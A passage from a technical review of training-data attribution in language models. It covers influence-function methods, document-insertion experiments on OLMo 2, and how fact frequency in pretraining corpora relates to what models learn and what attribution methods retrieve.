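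The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on samples of Common Corpus ranging from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They studied four grammatical patterns, using pairs of sentences in which only one is correct:

- reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself";
- words such as "anymore" that need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore" against "I'm playing anymore";
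- "there" followed by a quantity, as in "There are few cars" against "There are all cars";
- question word order, as in "Which girls ran?" against "Which ran girls?"

For each pair, they ranked a pool of 5 million sentences by how much more each one supported the correct sentence than the incorrect one. The patterns were as common in the pool as in the full corpus. The table gives the results for the largest corpus. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gave the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would give 50%. The last three columns show the share of the top ten sentences that contain the pattern. GradSim compares gradients without a curvature correction, and K-FAC is a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC.

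| Pattern | Accuracy, full → filtered | Pairs kept | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% → 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Words that need a negative | 86.0% → 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "There" with a quantity | 98.1% → 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Question word order | 58.7% → 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC was the best of the three on every pattern. The filtered model's accuracy fell to chance or below for reflexives and question order, so the original model probably learned these patterns from the sentences the filters removed. Accuracy on "there" stayed high, perhaps because the pattern is easy to learn and the filter missed some examples. In a hand-checked sample, that filter caught 78% of the sentences with the pattern. The question-order filter caught only 62%, and 38% of the sentences it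 flagged did not have the pattern, so the scores in that row are based on noisy labels.

#### Sentences that support a pattern indirectly

For reflexives, about seven in ten of K-FAC's top sentences did not contain the pattern, but most of these were related to it in some way. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun, which could plausibly help a model choose "himself". The experiment cannot show whether such sentences helped, because the researchers removed only sentences with the pattern. Testing this would require training another model without the related sentences.

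For reflexives and words that need a negative, K-FAC did much worse when it ranked sentences by their support for the correct sentence alone. A researcher tracing an ordinary answer usually has no matching incorrect version to compare it with, so the figures for these two patterns are probably optimistic for practical use.

#### Facts

Facts were harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues used BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 facts that each link two entities, such as a country and its capital. Only 601 of these facts have both entities together in at least ten sentences of the Common Corpus sample, so the researchers also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, where 3,221 facts meet the same threshold.

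For each supported fact the full model had learned, every sentence mentioning both entities was removed, along with many mentioning only one. Accuracy on the supported facts fell only slightly, from 18.8% to 15.1% for Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia.

The small drop for Wikipedia is the net result of larger changes in both directions. The filtered model lost 261 facts but correctly answered 158 others that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to competition between answers. For example, with "Warsaw" filtered out, the model may no longer choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic and may correctly choose "Prague" instead. The two models also saw their data in different orders, and the researchers used only one seed, so chance may explain some of the gains and losses. The full model may have learned some of the 261 lost facts from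 sentences that were not removed.

The influence methods found the sources of facts less reliably than the sources of most grammatical patterns. For the Common Corpus model, at most 35% of their top ten sentences mentioned both entities in a fact, compared with at most 26% for the Wikipedia model. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind.

For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two entities. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attribute to unit normalisation, since it gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. The scoring may also be too strict, because it counts sentences that mention only one entity as misses even if the entity is rare. The researchers' filter removed those rare-entity sentences, and the model may have needed them to learn the fact.

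BM25 usually does better than the influence methods on facts, but it did worse here because the ranking compared a right answer with a wrong one. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the shared words cancel out, leaving BM25 to search for "France". It improved substantially when it ranked sentences by the correct answer alone, as most studies do.

### The effect of one document on OLMo 2

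These experiments all remove or score many documents at once. Banaei and colleagues measured the effect of documents that a model read once during a developer's real training recipe. Ai2 released the mid-training run of OLMo 2 1B with its exact data order, so the researchers could repeat the run and change only the documents they chose.

They collected 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and how well the model predicted them beforehand. They inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, and used the other as a control. The inserted text replaced 0.135% of the 50 billion tokens, and the rest stayed in the original order. Ai2's released model therefore serves as a baseline trained without the insertions.

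The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs in which the model trained on the inserted document once and had not trained on it before. On average, training on a document raised the log-probability of its text by 0.0221 per token more than its control's, which makes each token about 2.2% more likely. The inserted document gained more than its control in 85.4% of pairs. With this many randomised pairs, there is no reasonable doubt that training on a document once has an effect.

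However, the effect is a poor guide to whether any one document was in the training data. Banaei and colleagues compared the new model with Ai2's and tried to identify the inserted documents by how much more likely their text had become. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the controls, they identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents. At that rate, if one document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be false alarms. Scaling each document's change by its estimated noise raised the share identified to 8.8%.

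Individual documents are hard to identify because the effect varies so much. The average difference within a pair was 0.0221, but its standard deviation was 0.0309. Averaging over several pairs reduces the noise, and a standard formula gives the number needed:

pairs needed = ((1.645 + 0.842) / (mean / standard deviation))²

The constant 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. With a ratio of 0.71, the result is 12.3, so 13 matched pairs are enough. A model trained with a different random seed was nearly as good a reference as Ai2's matching run, requiring 14 pairs. Using the publicly available checkpoint from before mid-training as the reference required 87 pairs.

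The controls are essential because the insertions also changed the model's predictions for documents it was not trained on. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers, and papers left out of training gained 0.0421 per token, more than the 0.0232 that training on a paper itself added. When Banaei and colleagues used forum posts instead of other papers as controls for 13 papers the model had never been trained on, the test wrongly classed those papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

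Repetition made single documents much easier to detect. The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. At the 1% false-alarm threshold, the share of scientific papers detected rose from 6% with one copy to 41% with four and 79% with eight. The figures for multiple copies are based on only about 100 pairs each.

After the researchers ran Ai2's full post-training recipe on both models, 89% of the average effect remained. But the effects for individual pairs had a correlation of only 0.32 with their values before post-training, so the documents that most affected the base model were often not the ones that most affected the chatbot.

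### What this means for claims about one document

Suppose an attribution method ranks one page first for "Marie Curie was born in the city of Warsaw", and someone says that this page is why the model gives that answer. Banaei and colleagues tested an easier case. They measured a document's effect on its own text, where it is probably largest, and had a nearly identical model for comparison, but they still couldn't identify most of the documents. The effect of one page on a short answer to a question is likely to be smaller and harder to detect, although they didn't measure it.

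There are reasons not to read this result too pessimistically. With a fully open model, researchers can check whether a page was in the training data. Much of the noise came from inserting thousands of documents together. The controls' gains had a standard deviation of 0.0286, compared with 0.0075 for the difference between two runs with different seeds. A comparison model that lacked only one page might give clearer evidence, but every page tested would need its own training run. Mid-training also came after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, and a document that appears early in pretraining may have a quite different effect.

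A claim about a group of documents is much easier to support than one about a single document. A researcher can remove all the near-copies of a page, or every page that states Curie's birthplace, and retrain a small model with several seeds. The researcher then compares the results with those of models retrained without the same amount of randomly chosen text. This tests the group as a whole, with the top-ranked page treated as a candidate member.

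Even a correct score for a single document may hold for only one training run, so the page that mattered most to one copy of a model could be unimportant to another copy trained on the same text in a different order. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Differences between formats, such as the prominence of worked examples, did recur across runs.

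## Using frequency counts to ask where knowledge comes from

Retraining can show whether a group of documents affected a model, but every group tested needs new training runs. With a searchable corpus, a researcher can count how often thousands of facts occur and check, without retraining, whether the model answers questions about the common ones better. These counts cover the whole corpus, whereas most attribution studies score only a sample of it. However, the counts can't identify the page from which a model learned Marie Curie's birthplace.

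### From counts to accuracy

The researcher starts with a set of test questions and decides what to count for each one. For a question about Marie Curie's birthplace, the options include passages that mention her, passages that mention Warsaw, passages that mention both, and exact copies of a sentence that states the fact. The researcher then compares the model's accuracy on common and rare items, or calculates the correlation between count and accuracy. Because counts range from zero to millions, it helps to take logarithms or to group the items into bands that each cover a factor of ten.

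The hardest step is controlling for everything else that varies with frequency. Suppose a model correctly gives Marie Curie's birthplace as Warsaw but fails to name the small village where an obscure Polish chemist was born. Curie appears on far more pages, which could explain the difference. But the model could also have guessed Warsaw, which is a more likely birthplace for a Polish scientist than any one village. To separate these explanations, the researcher can compare facts that differ only in their counts, or change the counts and retrain the model.

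### The early studies, 2022 and 2023

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each whole number with fewer than seven digits appears in the Pile and tested arithmetic in three models trained on it, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The questions added or multiplied two numbers, as in "What is 23 times 18?", and the first number was always a common one below 100. GPT-J's multiplication accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher when the first number was 24 than when it was 23, which is rarer in the corpus.

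They summarised such differences as a performance gap, the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the items minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth. The table gives the gaps for GPT-J with two worked examples in the prompt. The two numbers counted as co-occurring if they appeared within five words of each other.

| Task | Average accuracy | Gap by frequency of the first number | Gap by co-occurrence of the two numbers | Gap by co-occurrence of the first number and the answer |
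|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 79.3 points | 89.9 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.7 points | 21.9 points |

Even the rare numbers in this test occurred millions of times, so GPT-J had trained on all of them often. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well with any of them. But small numbers and round ones such as 10 and 20 are both more common in ordinary text and easier to multiply by any method. Comparing 24 with 23, which are almost the same size, avoids most of this problem, but it is only one pair. When GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end, its accuracy was nearly perfect with eight examples in the prompt, and the gap between common and rare numbers was very small. Frequency seems to matter less once the model has learned a rule that works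 for every number.

For factual questions, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that contain the same entities as a question and its answer. They found these documents with entity linking, which identifies the person, place or thing that a name refers to. Models were more accurate on questions with more of these documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to be competitive on questions with little support in the corpus. Models have grown a great deal since then, but Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) still describe failures on low-frequency knowledge as persistent in their review, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*.

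When Biderman and colleagues tested Pythia checkpoints, accuracy began to correlate with the frequency of the terms in a question only after about 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The correlation may have appeared when the larger models became able to do the tasks at all. Frequency could have mattered earlier without producing a measurable gap in accuracy, because a model that gets nearly every question wrong does badly on both common and rare terms.

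All of these results are correlations. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate the causal effect without retraining, using only observed data and a formal model of how training data influences predictions. They concluded that co-occurrence counts influence model predictions, and that models therefore rely on shallow heuristics. Such an estimate depends on assumptions about what else affects the answer. For example, if Warsaw is both common near Polish names and an easy guess, an analysis that includes only the co-occurrence count will attribute the effect of the guess to the count.

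### Counts and the model's internal states

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, related counts to how a model stores facts. When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", it turns an internal state for "Miles Davis", which is a long list of numbers, into another state from which it predicts "trumpet". For some relations, one simple formula approximates this step for nearly every subject:

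object state ≈ W × subject state + b

W is a matrix and b is a list of numbers, and both are the same for all musicians. Merullo and colleagues estimated them from eight examples per relation. To test the formula, they used it to edit the state for "Miles Davis" so that the model would output "guitar" as his instrument. The relation's causality score is the share of such edits that work. A relation with a high score has a linear representation.

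The researchers measured 24 relations, such as a country's largest city and a company's chief executive, in GPT-J and two OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For OLMo, they reconstructed the training sequences and counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same sequence, at eight checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. This took 900 processors about a day. For GPT-J, they used WIMBD's counts, which cover whole documents. In OLMo, the sequence counts were about 94% of the document counts.

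In the OLMo models, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the co-occurrence count, 0.66 with the subject's frequency and 0.59 with the object's. On their own, these counts account for about 67%, 44% and 35% of the variation in causality (the squared correlations). The co-occurrence count is the best predictor of the three, as one would expect if the model learns a fact from text that mentions both entities. But entities that often appear together also tend to be common individually, so the three counts account for some of the same variation.

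Linear representations also seem to form once a relation appears often enough in the training data. When the average co-occurrence count for a relation passed about 1,000 in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J or 4,000 in OLMo 1B, its average causality score was above 0.9. Relations that reached the threshold early in training had the linear representation early, which suggests that the number of exposures matters more than how far training has progressed.

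The threshold applies to a relation's average, so 1,000 co-occurrences for a particular fact don't mean that a model knows that fact. A model can also answer correctly about relations far below the threshold. In OLMo 7B's pretraining data, stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The causality score for this relation was 44%, yet the model gave the right constellation 84% of the time with five examples in the prompt. Across relations, co-occurrence counts correlated less with accuracy (0.74) than with causality.

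Merullo and colleagues also reversed the analysis, estimating counts from a model's internal states. They trained a predictor on OLMo 7B and applied it to GPT-J, treating GPT-J's corpus as unknown. Its estimate of an object's count was within a factor of ten of the true number 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only the model's answer probabilities and accuracy, and 31% for always predicting the average count. It did much worse on subject-object pairs. With the models swapped, it was right for 68% of pairs, against 67% for the average. Individual estimates can also be far off. The predictor estimated 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, but the true number is 27,094. For models with private training data, this method gives a rough idea of how common a name was, but it can't replace a search of the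 corpus.

### Removing mentions and retraining

If models learn a fact from text that mentions both of its entities, removing that text should prevent the learning. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested this on OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. From 12 relations, they chose facts that the model first answered correctly at a particular early checkpoint and still answered correctly much later. They then returned to the preceding checkpoint, replaced some of the documents in the next 500 training steps (150 for the larger model) with unrelated ones, and trained again. They ran each version five times because even exact repeats gave different results.

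| Documents replaced | Share of all documents | Accuracy on the chosen facts |
|---|---|---|
| Those that mention both entities | 0.5% to 4.7% | Lower, but still 30.7 to 66.5 points above the baseline |
| Those that mention either entity | 17.3% to 43.7% | No learning left |

The baseline always gives the most common answer for the relation. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the effect was specific to the facts whose documents were removed. Nadkarni and colleagues also did the opposite: they took documents that mention both entities from the next stretch of training and showed them to the model earlier. The model then got more of those facts right at the earlier checkpoint, but not all of them.

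Documents that mention both entities therefore help, but the model learned many of the facts without the ones in that stretch. Replacing every document that mentions either entity is a much less precise test. For Curie, it would remove everything in that stretch about her or Warsaw, including every statement of her birthplace and any evidence that Warsaw is a city where people are born. The result shows that the model needed some of those documents, but not which ones.

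Kandpal and colleagues had faced a similar problem with a full pretraining run. According to Nadkarni and colleagues, Kandpal's group removed every document in which the entities of chosen questions occur together, 30% of the corpus. Removing that much text also changes how common other words and topics are, so the missing facts may not be the only cause of a change in accuracy.

Many exam questions have no obvious pair of entities to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each question, using either BM25 or a neural search method called DPR. Across three benchmarks and both model sizes, replacing BM25's documents had the larger effect on accuracy in all six comparisons. On SciQ, a set of four-option science questions where random guessing would score 25%, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3% without BM25's documents and to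 59.4% without DPR's. This is direct evidence that BM25 finds documents that affect what a model learns. However, the replacements changed up to 21.3% of the text in the stretch, so part of the fall may come from losing science writing in general.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further and replaced the names of people, places and other entities with labels such as PERSON184 throughout pretraining. Each entity kept the same label within a document but could have a different one in the next, so the model couldn't connect facts across documents. They trained models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 20 billion tokens, alongside ordinary models trained on the original text.

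On LAMA, a benchmark of simple facts, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens of anonymised text scored 3.7% without any supporting text, compared with 33.8% for its counterpart trained on ordinary text. When both models were given a relevant passage, the anonymised model scored higher, at 45.6% against 38.9%. Cohen and colleagues conclude that anonymising names suppresses stored knowledge but leaves the ability to read and reason intact.

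The fall from 33.8% to 3.7% is weaker evidence about the source of knowledge than it looks, because Cohen and colleagues describe anonymising the input at test time as well. "Marie Curie was born in" would become "PERSON1 was born in", which no model could complete correctly, whatever it had learned. The software also missed an estimated 10% to 13% of names in the pretraining text, so a little factual text remained. A more informative test would give the anonymised model the real names and check whether it had learned anything from those remaining mentions, although a model that has rarely trained on names might process them badly.

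### Facts that survive

Nadkarni and colleagues suggest several explanations for how the model learned some facts without documents naming both entities. It may have learned them partly from earlier training, which the researchers left unchanged. It may have combined documents, for instance one that connects Curie to a school and another that places the school in Warsaw. Or it may have learned from text about similar entities.

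Earlier training can't be the whole explanation. When Sindlinger and colleagues filtered the whole corpus to remove sentences that mention both entities, the retrained model still recalled about 60% of the facts that the full Wikipedia model had learned, and 54% in the Common Corpus experiment.

That filter worked on single sentences, so it could miss an article that names Curie in one sentence and gives her birthplace in the next. Nadkarni and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing whole documents, but only during a short stretch of training. No experiment has yet removed whole documents from the entire corpus without also removing much of its text.

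Some of the surviving facts are probably good guesses. A model may have an answer prior, which is a tendency to favour one answer whatever the subject. Merullo and colleagues excluded a relation that gives the continent of a landmark from their analysis because the answer was Antarctica 74% of the time. A model that had learned nothing about individual landmarks could score 74% by always giving that answer. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a fact as learned only if the model chose the right answer for three different wordings of the question. That rules out most random lucky guesses, but a model with a strong prior would give the same answer to all three.

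Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, looked at the relationship without removing anything. They trained eight small models, with 172 million to 432 million parameters, on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact in the BEAR benchmark, they counted the sentences that mention both entities, allowing for alternative names. They then fitted a curve to all the models' answers:

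probability of a right answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of matching sentences and α measures how quickly a model learns from repetition. A model with 360 million parameters based on the Llama design had the highest α, 0.120. On the curve, that model has a 12% chance of getting a fact right with no matching sentences, 34% with ten, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000. Christoph and colleagues suggest that models could answer correctly without matches because the matching missed some statements of the facts, or because the models made educated guesses from related facts.

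BEAR's questions have about 32 possible answers on average, so random guessing would be right roughly 3% of the time, well below 12%. But the 12% comes from a fitted curve that doesn't fit common facts well. The same model correctly answered 85.4% of the facts with at least 1,024 matching sentences, while the curve doesn't reach that accuracy until about 3 million matching sentences. The model's actual accuracy on facts with zero matches could also differ from 12%.

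Model size helped mainly with rare facts. Among the Llama-type models, the larger one correctly answered 32.7% of facts with fewer than 1,024 matches, and the smaller one 29.1%. The smaller one was slightly ahead on the more common facts, at 88.7% against 85.4%. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' earlier finding that larger models are better at learning rare facts.

It remains unclear how much of the surviving knowledge comes from statements that the search missed, how much from guessing and how much from combining documents. To test for guessing, a researcher could set aside the facts whose answer is the most common one for their relation and count how many of the others survive, since those that do are unlikely to be simple guesses. Reading a sample of the remaining documents about the subjects of these facts would show whether some still state the facts in other words. Combining documents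 is harder to test, because the researcher would have to find the linking documents, remove them and retrain the model.

### TrackStar's top documents by fact frequency

Frequency also affects what an attribution method returns. Chang and colleagues counted the C4 passages that mention both entities in each of their facts, grouped the facts by this count, and examined TrackStar's top ten passages for each query within each group. They sorted the passages by whether they state the fact, mention both entities without stating it, mention only one, or mention neither. Matching part of a name, such as a surname, counted as a partial match.

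For facts with 100 to 1,000 co-occurrences, close to 40% of the top passages TrackStar retrieved stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. At most 1,000 of the corpus's 365 million passages mention both entities in these facts, so a random passage would have at most a 1 in 365,000 chance of stating the fact, and TrackStar did far better than that. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts. For facts with more than 10,000 co-occurrences, the share of passages that stated the fact and the share that matched the entities both fell.

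The share is lower for rare facts partly because few passages state them. If only three passages in C4 state a fact, they can fill at most three of the top ten places, so the share can't exceed 30%. A better measure for rare facts would be the share of all supporting passages that reach the top ten, which requires knowing how many there are.

Answer priors may account for many of the partial matches. A passage that mentions Warsaw but not Curie could help make "Warsaw" a default answer to questions that ask for a city, and so influence the model's answer to a question about Curie. For the queries that the model got wrong, only 7.1% of the passages TrackStar returned for the wrong answer supported it. Far more were partial matches, as one would expect if most wrong answers were guesses.

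Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used K-FAC on their Wikipedia model. Only 19% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both entities in a fact. Between 4% and 9% contained the relation with a different answer, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany for a question about France, and between 2% and 13% contained the relation without either entity. Sentences with a different answer could plausibly teach the model what form an answer should take. But as with the passages about Warsaw, nobody has removed these sentences and retrained the model to see whether its answers change.

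Chang and colleagues give two possible reasons for the drop above 10,000 co-occurrences. One is saturation, which would let other passages outrank those that state a fact the model learned long ago. Results on the CATT benchmark offer some support, since the recall of gradient methods also tended to fall there as more documents taught each fact. But TrackStar's MRR rose during pretraining, whereas saturation should lower it as the model learns more facts. Because MRR is averaged over all the queries, the rise could hide a fall for the most common ones.

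The other reason is bad data. The highest range includes facts about things named with ordinary words, such as the place in Finland called "City". Any page that contains both "city" and "Finland" adds to its count, even if it has nothing to do with the place. A low score on such a query is therefore weak evidence about the method.

Removing every fact whose subject is an ordinary word should eliminate the drop if the bad queries are responsible. If saturation is responsible, the drop should remain after that removal but shrink when the researcher computes the scores from an earlier checkpoint, before the model had learned the facts well. Akyürek and colleagues saw this kind of improvement with checkpoints from before their model had learned the facts.

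### How frequency can make a method look right

Suppose a researcher wants to show that an attribution method finds the documents a model learned from. The researcher runs the method on 1,000 facts, half rare and half common, and notes whether a supporting document appears in the top ten results for each. If the method works, the model should know a larger share of the facts for which the method found a source than of the facts for which it didn't.

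| Facts | Answered correctly when the method found a source | Answered correctly when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 250 of 500 (50%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| 500 rare facts | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| 500 common facts | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Across all facts, the model is right two and a half times as often when the method has found a source. But there is no difference within the rare facts or within the common ones, so the overall gap is due to frequency. A common fact has more supporting documents, so at least one of them is more likely to reach the top ten, and the model is also more likely to know the fact. BM25 could produce the same table, although its rankings don't depend on the model.

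The test would support the method if an accuracy gap remained within the bands. For example, the model might correctly answer 260 of the 400 common facts with a source (65%) but only 40 of the 100 without one (40%). The total for common facts is still 300 out of 500, but finding a source now helps predict whether the model answers correctly, even when the fact's frequency is known.

Two bands are rarely enough, because a band that runs from 1,000 to a million co-occurrences still mixes moderately common facts with extremely common ones, and the same false pattern can appear inside it. Narrower bands solve this but contain fewer facts, so the percentages are noisier. Choosing the same number of queries from each band, as Chang and colleagues roughly did, ensures that rare facts are represented, but a single average across all queries can still mislead.

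Bands based on co-occurrence also don't control for how readily the model guesses each answer. Two French writers, one born in Paris and the other in Lyon, could have equal co-occurrence counts with their birthplaces and fall in the same band, although the model would guess "Paris" far more readily. The model would be right more often about Paris, and a method that favours passages about famous cities would find more of the sources for those facts. Separating facts with the usual answer for the relation from those with an unusual answer removes much of this bias. Unusual answers are the better test because the model is unlikely to get them right without having learned something about the subject.

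## Tracing behaviours that no single document states

A search for where a model learned Marie Curie's birthplace can start from the names "Marie Curie" and "Warsaw", but many behaviours that people want to trace offer no such search terms. Suppose a model answers 21 when asked for (7 − 4) × 7. Thousands of pages state that 3 × 7 = 21, but the model could equally have learned to multiply from pages of sums that never come to 21. Grammar, tone, toxic language and expressions of confidence raise the same difficulty. A model that writes "the boys hurt themselves" has probably learned to match the pronoun to the noun from an enormous number of sentences, few of which mention boys and each of which changed the model very slightly.

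A researcher can still label the documents that plainly show a behaviour, but such labels are often too broad to be a useful test. In the Wikipedia corpus that Dai and colleagues used to study grammar, 18.3% of the sentences have a phrase between the subject and its verb, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". Ten sentences picked at random would include at least one of these 87% of the time, so finding one near the top of a ranking is little evidence that the attribution method works. The labels also leave out documents that helped the model without showing the behaviour.

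### Substitutes for labels

One substitute is to sort the top-ranked documents by type, such as computer code, encyclopedia articles or worked solutions, and compare each type's share with its share of the whole candidate pool. If code makes up 5% of the pool and 10% of the top documents, it is over-represented twofold. Without this comparison the result can mislead, because most of the top documents from a corpus of web pages will be web pages regardless of the method.

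Another is to contrast the output with a nearly identical one that lacks the behaviour:

contrast score of z = influence of z on the output with the behaviour − influence of z on the output without it

Subtracting the two query gradients before scoring gives the same result, so the contrast adds almost no computation. In the invented example below, a model replies to a comment with an insult, and the researcher compares the insult with a polite reply to the same comment.

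| Document | Influence on the insult | Influence on the polite reply | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long page of ordinary conversation | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Article on the topic of the comment | 6 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| Thread of insults about something else | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The thread of insults ranks last on the first score but first on the contrast. However, the contrast helps explain only why the model gave this reply instead of the polite one. It leaves out documents that taught the model to reply to comments at all, and the ranking could change with a different polite reply.

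Removal tests, in which researchers retrain the model without the top-ranked documents, need no labels. Matlin and colleagues caution that even when changing the data has the intended effect, this doesn't confirm the researcher's explanation for it. If deleting pages of worked arithmetic makes a model worse at sums, the cause could be the loss of the method those pages demonstrate, or just the loss of text full of numbers.

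### Simple mathematics and worked solutions

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compares the documents that influence factual answers with those that influence simple mathematical reasoning. The researchers gave 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions to each of two Cohere models, which had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The reasoning questions asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of the line through two points, or the solution of a linear equation. The models worked step by step, and the researchers used only question types that a model answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

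They used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each. For each question, they searched the 500 highest-ranked documents with the help of a larger model and checked its finds by hand. For reasoning questions, they also counted a hit when separate documents supplied the individual steps.

| | 7B, factual | 7B, reasoning | 35B, factual | 35B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
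| Questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 7.4% | 30% | 0% |
| Times the answer appeared in total | 30 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

(Two appearances cannot cover more than 5% of 40 questions, so the 7.4% looks slightly too high, but the contrast with 55% is clear either way.)

Even for facts, the top documents contained the answer only 30% to 55% of the time, partly because the pool held just 2.5 billion tokens and probably missed many of the sources. The larger model's questions were also more obscure, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. Scoring the whole corpus would add the missing sources but also irrelevant pages, so the percentages could rise or fall.

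Ruis and colleagues checked whether the answers to the reasoning questions were absent from the pool. In a random part of the pool, they found documents containing solution steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but none of these documents had reached the top 500. They found only three such steps for the slope and equation questions, so absence remains a reasonable explanation for those.

Documents that show how to do the calculation ranked highly instead. For the slope questions, the top 100 included code or a formula for computing a slope in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in height by the difference in width. The same few documents recurred across questions, with only eight different ones for the larger model. A document's influence on one slope question predicted its influence on another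 well, whereas most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly vanished, although the formatting of the steps accounted for some of the original correlation. Code was also over-represented. Documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common in the top portions of the reasoning rankings as in the pool. StackExchange documents were similarly over-represented among those that made the answers less likely.

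Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply general procedures to these problems instead of retrieving answers. They acknowledge that the models may instead depend on rare documents that the sample missed. They consider this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, and it is hard to explain the recurrence of slope formulas across questions that way. Their account fits less well with one result from the larger model, where influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts. One would expect the reverse if reasoning draws a little on each of many documents. The researchers suspect noise, since the top document for the query with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to the question.

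Ruis and colleagues tested their scores by changing the data only in fine-tuning. When they removed influential documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and retrained it, accuracy on reasoning and reading comprehension fell significantly more than after random removal. This supports the method, but nobody has removed the slope formulas from the pretraining data to see whether the models stop solving slope problems. Outsiders can't try, because the corpus is private. Ettinger and colleagues point out that with Olmo 3 anyone can trace a model's reasoning back to its training data. A study of Olmo 3 could also include the mid-training and post-training stages, which Ruis and colleagues left out.

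### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

In the grammar experiments of Sindlinger and colleagues, influence methods ranked many sentences highly that were related to a pattern without containing it, and the experiments couldn't show whether those sentences had helped. Dai and colleagues designed theirs to answer that question. They studied 15 grammatical patterns with pairs of sentences of which only one is correct, and their score is a contrast within each pair:

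margin = log-probability of the correct sentence − log-probability of the incorrect one

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−margin)))

The loss gives more weight to pairs on which the model is undecided. A pair with a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.5, and one with a margin of 3 has a weight of about 0.05. The experiment then had four steps for each pattern:

1. Rank all 2.4 million training sentences by their influence on this loss.
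2. Discard the sentences that contain the pattern, using hand-written rules.
3. Take the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that remain, about 2.5% of the corpus, as the indirect evidence.
4. Retrain the model without them, from the same starting parameters and in the same order, and test it on pairs that played no part in the ranking.

The models had 67 million parameters. The researchers trained five on the full corpus, each from different starting parameters, and 270 more with some sentences removed, which took about 5,700 hours on high-end graphics processors.

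Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every pattern in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Compared with the full model, accuracy on a pattern fell by a median of 11.4 points when its own indirect evidence was removed, but by only 0.3 points when another pattern's evidence was removed.

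One pattern requires a reflexive pronoun to agree with the right noun, as in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" (the wrong version ends in "itself"). Its indirect evidence included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", where the reflexive agrees with the subject but no clause separates them. Such partial matches were common. In the 11 patterns where the researchers could measure it, the indirect evidence met the pattern's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

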